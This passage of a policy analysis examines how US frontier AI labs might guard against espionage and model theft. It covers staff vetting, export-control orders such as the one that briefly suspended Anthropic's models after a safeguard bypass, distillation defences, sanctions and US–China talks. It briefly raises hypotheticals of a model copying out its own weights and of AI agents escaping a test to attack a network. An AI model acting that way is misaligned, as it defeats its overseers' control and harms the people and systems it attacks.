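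Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June with the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits, held roughly 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. They also used laboratory facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. One person can be counted several times, and much of the work may have been open science. The senators asked whether any of these people could access export-controlled technology, which would be more useful to know than the totals.

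Cotton has also championed a bill that would bar citizens of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia from the laboratories unless they obtained a waiver. Han reports in *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* that Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, recommended a similar default ban on Chinese nationals. Waivers would make the ban less sweeping, but officials would have to investigate each applicant before granting one. If the department has too few people to vet Chinese scientists now, it would also have too few to decide on waivers, unless it refused nearly everyone.

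A similar ban at Google would have stopped Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, but not Anthony Levandowski, who took files to Uber. It also would not have applied to the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government briefly limited access to frontier models for foreigners of every nationality. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from such models, but industry objections kept the idea out of President Trump's 2 June 2026 executive order on AI, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites.

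A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of partners working on cyber defence got Mythos 5, which had fewer. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either version to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

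The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

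Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's foreign employees could then use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

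On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. The government can still issue a similar order for another model or another company.

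The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, often of chip technology to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

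The order was a poor defence against spies on Anthropic's staff. It responded to what outsiders might do with the model. It restricted a Canadian engineer as much as a Chinese intelligence officer, and it would not have stopped an American insider from stealing.

A permanent rule of this kind would do far more damage than an 18-day one. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that a permanent rule could make frontier development unprofitable or illegal, given how many foreigners work on the models. The amount of work Anthropic lost during the suspension might have shown how much a lab depends on its foreign staff, but the company's announcements give no figure for it.

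### Security clearances

A third option is to require government security clearances for the most sensitive jobs, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Investigators would examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, using powers and records that companies lack.

Requiring security clearances would exclude most foreigners. With rare exceptions, the US government grants them only to citizens, so a British researcher or a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence would be ineligible, while a naturalised citizen born in China could apply. Companies also cannot issue clearances themselves. The government grants them to people who need classified information, and most work at a frontier lab is not classified.

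Clearances do not stop every spy. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI were American-born and held high clearances, and both spied for Moscow for years. A lab that relied on clearances would still have to limit and monitor what cleared staff could copy.

### Vetting scaled to access

Companies in other industries already work with sensitive technology without barring all foreigners. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule has applied for decades to chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities. It does not treat permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons.

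These employers use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-checks. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt such plans and also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. A chipmaker's records of who opened which file would not be enough for a lab, because an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

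Three hypothetical employees show how a plan might work. The first is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who designs the lab's chat app and uses only the public model. The lab confirms her immigration status and checks her name against government lists of restricted people and organisations. Her job involves no controlled technology, so she needs no licence. Her account cannot open unreleased models or weights.

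The second, also a Chinese citizen on a work visa, tests an unreleased model. The lab asks about his foreign ties and logs his sessions. He can test the model on mathematics and ordinary programming, but his manager also wants him to find out whether it can help someone build a chemical weapon. Its answers on that subject could be controlled information. If they fell under the Commerce Department's rules, the lab could apply for a licence in his name, attach his CV and keep him off the test until the department decided. If they fell under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy would be to refuse a licence, so a colleague would have to run that test, but the researcher could keep the rest of his job.

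The third is an engineer from Ohio who can copy the model's weights. She is a US citizen, so the deemed-export rule does not apply to her, and a plan written only to satisfy export law would leave her out. But she could do more damage than the other two, so the lab checks her most thoroughly. It reviews her debts, foreign interests and outside work, and repeats the review for as long as she has this access. It also requires a second person to approve any transfer of weights.

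The second employee's case also shows that the legal categories match the risk poorly. If he became a permanent resident, the lab would no longer need a licence for him, but his parents in China would be just as exposed to pressure.

### The "substantive contacts" test

Just Security suggests borrowing a test from the rule for foreign companies that receive American military technology. Under that rule, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. The test is whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing business or financial ties, or contact with their agents or citizens.

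The test is better than a nationality ban because it could identify an American engineer with a secret consulting job in Shenzhen. But a lab that applied it literally would come close to banning Chinese nationals, because nearly all of them have continuing contact with Chinese citizens, if only their parents. So do many Chinese Americans. The original rule presumes that anyone with substantive contacts is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. A lab could use the categories without presuming risk, and treat a weekly call to a mother in Wuhan differently from undisclosed payments by a Chinese company.

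The test also depends on people answering honestly. Ding did not tell Google about his Chinese companies, and he might have lied on a form too. A form would still have helped, because a false answer is easier to prove than an intention to spy. A check at hiring would probably have missed him, since he began copying files about three years later.

### Help from the government

A company can check an applicant's references, but it cannot see what intelligence agencies know about a recruiter who contacted her. In June 2026 President Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (Office of the Federal Register, 2026), or NSPM-11. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting"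 as one form this help could take, though companies do not have to accept it.

Gekker and colleagues also recommend vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. The experts they consulted did not place such vetting among their top ten priorities, but did include a broader partnership between government and labs.

Government vetting could protect innocent staff from amateur investigations by their employers, but it could also end their careers for reasons they never learn. Under Just Security's proposal, the agencies would keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, so a researcher whom an agency had confused with someone else could not correct the mistake. Such mistakes are more likely for people with Chinese names, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. An independent reviewer with access to the secret file would provide some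 protection, as would a rule that an adverse recommendation could limit a person's access but not end their employment.

### What the law allows

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, restricts secret background checks. An employer that pays an outside investigator for a report on someone's character or way of life must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

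He has a point that real agents could learn from the report what gave them away. But most people who ask for a copy will be innocent, and they find errors by reading it. Just Security suggests that Congress override the state's procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. If Congress did, those employees would need another way to challenge a mistake.

Federal discrimination law distinguishes between national origin and citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race or national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. A lab cannot lawfully reject a US citizen because her family is Chinese. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a rule against hiring non-citizens was not, in itself, national-origin discrimination, but that such a rule would be illegal if its purpose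 or effect was to discriminate by national origin. A lab that hired Britons and Indians but refused Chinese citizens would find it much harder to argue that its rule was unrelated to national origin.

The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII has a similar exception for official security programmes, but a company's own fear of espionage does not satisfy either exception.

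Employers can also break the law by applying export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had made permanent residents show foreign passports, which the law did not require. A lab would run a similar risk if it asked all its Chinese-born staff for extra documents, including the many whom the export rules do not cover.

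### The same checks for everyone

The narrowest change would be to ask everyone with the same access the same questions, regardless of citizenship. Anyone who could copy weights would have to disclose outside jobs, foreign payments and approaches from strangers, and the lab would monitor their downloads. Labs could still apply stricter checks to people with more access, as the proposed SL5 standard does. This policy is easier to defend in court than a rule only for foreigners, and it also covers American thieves.

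Fully investigating every employee would be wasteful. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 100 of whom can access the model weights, and a full investigation takes 40 hours. Investigating everyone would take 200,000 hours, or about 111 investigators working for a year, while investigating only the 100 with access would take two or three investigators.

Asking everyone the same questions can still affect groups differently. Chinese nationals will say yes more often than people born in the US when asked whether they have family abroad, so the lab should treat a yes as a reason to offer help, not to open an investigation.

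### Security gained and talent lost

Excluding foreign researchers could strengthen the Chinese labs it is meant to hold back. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. This is roughly true. A researcher who cannot work in San Francisco might go to London or Singapore instead, but China is the obvious alternative for many, and Beijing recruits actively.

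The US can lose a great deal when even one researcher returns to China. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which now makes some of the best open-weight models. Nobody forced Yang out, so his case is not evidence of what a ban would do.

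Dismissing Chinese staff would also release some of the knowledge a lab wants to protect. In the previous section's hypothetical lab, 600 of the 3,000 employees were Chinese nationals, and each was five times as likely to be a spy as other employees were. Dismissing all 600 would remove about 1.3 of the 2.3 expected spies. If a tenth of them then joined Chinese employers, the same share as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 60 experienced people would take what they remembered to China. The share may be higher among people who had just been dismissed for their citizenship, especially if every American lab had the same rule and their visas required a job.

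One well-placed spy could still do more harm than those 60, because a spy can copy weights and keep reporting for years, while former employees have only their memories and remain bound by confidentiality agreements. Banning only new recruits would avoid the sudden loss of knowledge, but the lab would gradually have fewer researchers from the largest source of top AI talent.

There is little evidence on either the benefits or the harms of a ban. Nobody has published a count of spies at frontier labs, so it is unknown how many a ban would remove. Studies of talent track people who publish academic papers, not lab staff, and cannot separate the effect of American restrictions from the attraction of better jobs in China. Beijing has also begun to restrict travel. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies have asked leading engineers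 to hand over their passports. If fewer Chinese researchers come to the United States in the next few years, these curbs may be part of the reason.

Given that uncertainty, a company-wide ban is hard to justify, because the harm would be large and fairly certain and nobody can estimate the benefit. Strictness is much easier to justify for the few dozen people who can copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards. A lab could turn down a candidate for one of those jobs over hidden payments or a threat it could not reduce, and still employ that person elsewhere.

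## Security standards, prosecutions and sanctions

Developers and governments can also make theft harder without asking where an employee comes from. They can set security rules for the labs, share intelligence with them, prosecute thieves, punish the companies that benefit, or negotiate with Beijing. A measure that blocks one route may leave others open. Sanctions on a Chinese AI company, for example, won't keep a hacker out of a lab's network.

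### Rules for the developers

RAND's Security Levels are voluntary, but a California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report a theft of those weights to the state, but only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer could lose its weights to a spy without having to report it under that rule.

A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum for safeguards on powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte and published a revised outline in November 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton,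 has also set up committees whose work includes reporting and response mechanisms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

A legal minimum for security would partly answer Anthropic's argument that a company falls behind if it slows down alone, because its American rivals would have to meet the same requirements. To help against espionage, the law would have to cover training methods as well as weights, and require prompt reports of serious breaches even if no one was hurt. Companies may fear that such reports will leak or scare off customers, so the reports would probably have to be confidential.

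A bill that calls for guidance is easier to pass than one that imposes a duty. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Smaller developers might benefit most, since they are less likely to have their own detection teams. CNAS warns that published guidance should not describe detection methods in enough detail to help distillers avoid them.

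On 29 April 2026, Republican Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote about Chinese espionage to nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked for written answers by 26 May, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

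Most of their questions would be useful to ask any lab. They asked how many people can access the weights and how that number has changed. They asked whether the company can protect its weights from Chinese attackers, what it would need if it can't, and whether it would tell the government if it suspected a theft. They also asked what the company would do if one of its own models tried to copy out weights or pass information to China.

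Two of the senators' questions depend on origin. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which jobs it closed to them, but did not ask the same about citizens of Russia or any other country. It is hard to judge a lab's security from the number of Chinese nationals it employs unless the lab also reports what they can access, which the senators did request.

The senators supported their concerns partly by citing Linwei Ding's conviction, but the judge overturned the espionage counts four months later. They also said the US Department of Justice had "found" that Chinese national policies motivated him, though prosecutors had only alleged this.

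### Intelligence for the labs

A lab can see an account behaving strangely but may not know that the payment card belongs to a front company. An intelligence agency may know this, but it can't see the lab's logs. In its April 2026 memo on distillation, the White House therefore promised that the government would share information with AI companies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed in June, told the security agencies to work with companies that wanted help.

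Classification limits what the agencies can pass on. CNAS says that few AI companies have staff with security clearances or rooms approved for secret material. It suggests copying the approach of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which gives defence companies mostly unclassified warnings. For instance, an agency could tell a lab which internet addresses to block without revealing how it found them. CNAS also wants the government to sponsor clearances for a few security staff at each large company, so that they can receive information too sensitive to share this way.

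This plan needs far fewer clearances than a rule requiring one for everyone who works on a frontier model. But the cleared staff might know why an account was suspicious and be unable to explain it to the engineers who had to act.

The FBI can also give a defensive briefing to warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. A briefing treats the person as a potential victim, so it can protect an employee without accusing them of anything. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, received no such briefing about Alice Huang. The agencies may have had a reason not to warn him, because a warning can reveal that they are watching someone.

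Durns wants the government to give more briefings to companies, think tanks and charities, and to loosen the rules that restrict the FBI on university campuses. Those rules date from abuses during the protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s. Loosening them would do little for the frontier labs, whose staff mostly work off campus, and could renew the fear that the China Initiative caused among scientists.

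Labs also have to trust the government enough to admit their weaknesses. In testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) recommended that the security agencies advise companies when asked. But two months later, the Commerce Department responded to a report of a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards with an order that led the company to switch off two models. That may make companies hesitate to report their own weaknesses. The government could reassure them by promising not to penalize them based on what they report about a breach, unless they had been reckless or lied.

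### Prosecutions

In February 2023, a year after he ended the China Initiative, Matthew Olsen began co-leading the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce departments set it up to stop foreign adversaries from illegally obtaining sensitive technology. It combined the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. Its name referred to a kind of technology rather than a country, which avoided one of the problems Olsen had identified in the China Initiative.

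The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, but the government has since reportedly disbanded it. Prosecutors can still bring the same charges, but they may find it harder to combine a customs record in one city with an FBI file in another.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche had created it in a memo dated 13 October. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division, and it takes over the staff and open cases of an AI task force from January. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that, when the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI-related investigation or filing charges, except in emergencies.

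The task force's stated target is the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That clearly includes hackers who use Claude to break into a bank, but it might not include an engineer who copies a training method for a rival, so the task force is not a direct replacement for the strike force. It could still choose to take on theft cases, because Blanche also wrote in his memo that America's leadership in AI must be "safeguarded against compromise".

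In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed extending the deadline for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten. Their package would also let the Commerce Department's export bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. These changes would mainly help against smuggling networks, which can take years to uncover. The longer deadline would not have affected Ding's case, because agents arrested him less than two years after his first upload.

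Prosecution can punish a thief and perhaps deter others, but the United States usually can't arrest someone who stays in China. Prosecution also works badly when officials claim more than they can prove. Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked Ding's thefts, but the indictment describes an approach from a technology company.

### Checking customers

Distillation requires different defences, because the distiller poses as a customer. A developer can check a new customer's identity, payment method and IP address, then look for suspicious patterns in how the account is used. Resellers make the first three checks much less useful by hiding who the real customer is.

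Closing accounts one at a time doesn't stop these businesses either. CloseAI, a reselling service that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, according to CNAS. The most popular seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions.

Customers can also use Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which promises not to share their questions or Claude's answers with Anthropic. This protects ordinary customers' privacy but may keep Anthropic from detecting distillation. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give programmers access to many models through one connection, can also conceal who sent a request.

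CNAS proposes that companies pool warning signs as hashes, short codes calculated from a piece of text that don't reveal the text. If three companies each investigate a prompt only once they have seen it 10,000 times, a distiller could send it 8,000 times to each without triggering an investigation, but a shared database would show 24,000 copies. An ordinary hash changes completely if the distiller alters one word, so the companies would need a type that gives similar codes for similar text.

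Companies worry that sharing these signs could break competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they can disclose about customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about hacking should not raise competition concerns. CNAS wants similar guidance for sharing information about distillation. It also points out that, as of June 2026, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body best placed to run such a database.

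Some defences work regardless of who the customer is, so the company doesn't have to guess anyone's nationality. In October 2026, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could help them extract the model's reasoning. This limit may inconvenience programmers who had honest reasons to edit a conversation.

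### Sanctions on Chinese companies

Just Security argues that defences alone won't deter distillation, because a company caught doing it loses little more than its accounts. It recommends starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. The department can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against US interests. The department would not have to prove that a model's answers are trade secrets.

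Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put any company on the list over distillation. Zhipu's case suggests that a listing would not stop it. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic reported that the company was distilling Claude in the summer of 2026.

One legal explanation is that, according to CNAS, the department does not treat answering requests over the internet as an export of a controlled item, so a listing might not bar an American company from serving a listed customer. Listed companies can also work through new subsidiaries. A listing would mainly affect a company's supply of American chips, but that could still hurt it badly enough to change its behaviour.

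Just Security would next have the president issue an emergency order forbidding US cloud companies to sell the distillers computing power for training. If the distillers continued, the government would freeze their American assets and bar nearly all business with them. Just Security favours this gradual approach because a company has no reason to stop once it has suffered the worst penalty. CNAS would freeze the resellers' assets first. That would cause less disruption, but resellers can close and reopen under another name far more easily than Alibaba can.

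The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports objections that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. A developer can rewrite its terms at any time, so it could change who faced federal penalties.

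Critics of the bill want to limit it to systematic copying combined with deliberate account fraud. That would cover the campaigns Anthropic described, but not a student who ignored a clause in the terms of service. They also object that a proposed public list of distillers could be based on the AI companies' own accusations, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. This is sensible, because Anthropic has not published the records behind its findings.

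China could retaliate. The American labs do little business there, so Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a related rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would respond if Washington went ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

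Congress was also close to restricting chip sales further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defence bill. The bills would reduce what a thief could do with a stolen model, but they would not make models harder to steal.

### Talks with Beijing

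Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Neither government defined an incident or mentioned espionage in the wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the channel was for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

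The channel is therefore better suited to discussing accidents than spying. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. A government that steals a model's weights has no reason to announce it. The two subjects would overlap only if something went wrong with a stolen model, and the government that stole it would have to admit having it to use the channel.

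Espionage does not seem to have been a priority at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said they did not discuss the spying allegations involving Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Violations of a new agreement would be just as hard to prove, and it would have to cover insiders as well as hackers.

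Diplomacy can also delay enforcement. US media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and before the Shenzhen trip he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department still announced its data-centre rule three days before the meeting. Another summit is due in Miami in mid-December, so the president may again have to choose between imposing a new penalty and keeping the meeting friendly.

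### Which measures would have stopped the known incidents

| Incident | What would probably have helped most | What would have made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ding copies Google's files, 2022–23 | Alerts on uploads to personal accounts; fewer people with access | Security rules that cover only weights |
| A hacker enters OpenAI's messaging systems, 2023 | Keeping technical secrets off a shared staff forum | Sanctions on Chinese companies |
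| An employee allegedly hides a recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Regular searches of meeting rooms | Customer checks; sanctions on Chinese companies |
| Chinese companies distil Claude, 2026 | Customer checks, shared warning signs and limits on visible reasoning | Staff vetting; better protection of weights |
| Hackers impersonate an Anthropic employee, 2026 | Logins that work only on the genuine site | The AI incident channel |

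Google had the evidence it needed to catch Ding but did not look for it until he had resigned. An alert in May 2022 could have exposed him about a year and a half sooner. The FBI's search of his home helped ensure that an American court could try him. The sanctions on his company came more than two and a half years after the search, too late to protect the files.

A broadly worded duty to report breaches could have brought in the FBI after a hacker got into OpenAI in 2023, though it would not have kept the hacker out. Banks and Grassley asked about thefts by a "PRC or foreign-linked actor". OpenAI's executives believed the hacker had no foreign ties, so a duty limited to breaches by foreign actors would have let them stay silent. A company should have to report a breach first and let investigators work out who was responsible.

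OpenAI handled the recorder better by going to the FBI, which it could do without knowing which country, if any, stood to benefit.

The hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee used a fake login window. A passkey, a login stored on the user's device, would have defeated it because passkeys work only on the real website. But the person they approached worked at a think tank, so security rules for frontier developers would not have protected that person.

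No public case involves the kind of spy Coxon described, an employee of a frontier lab who secretly works for Chinese intelligence. If such a spy memorised a training method, the lab would have no upload to detect and no suspicious customer to block. It would have to limit how many people knew the method and rely on colleagues who felt safe reporting that a stranger had asked them about it.
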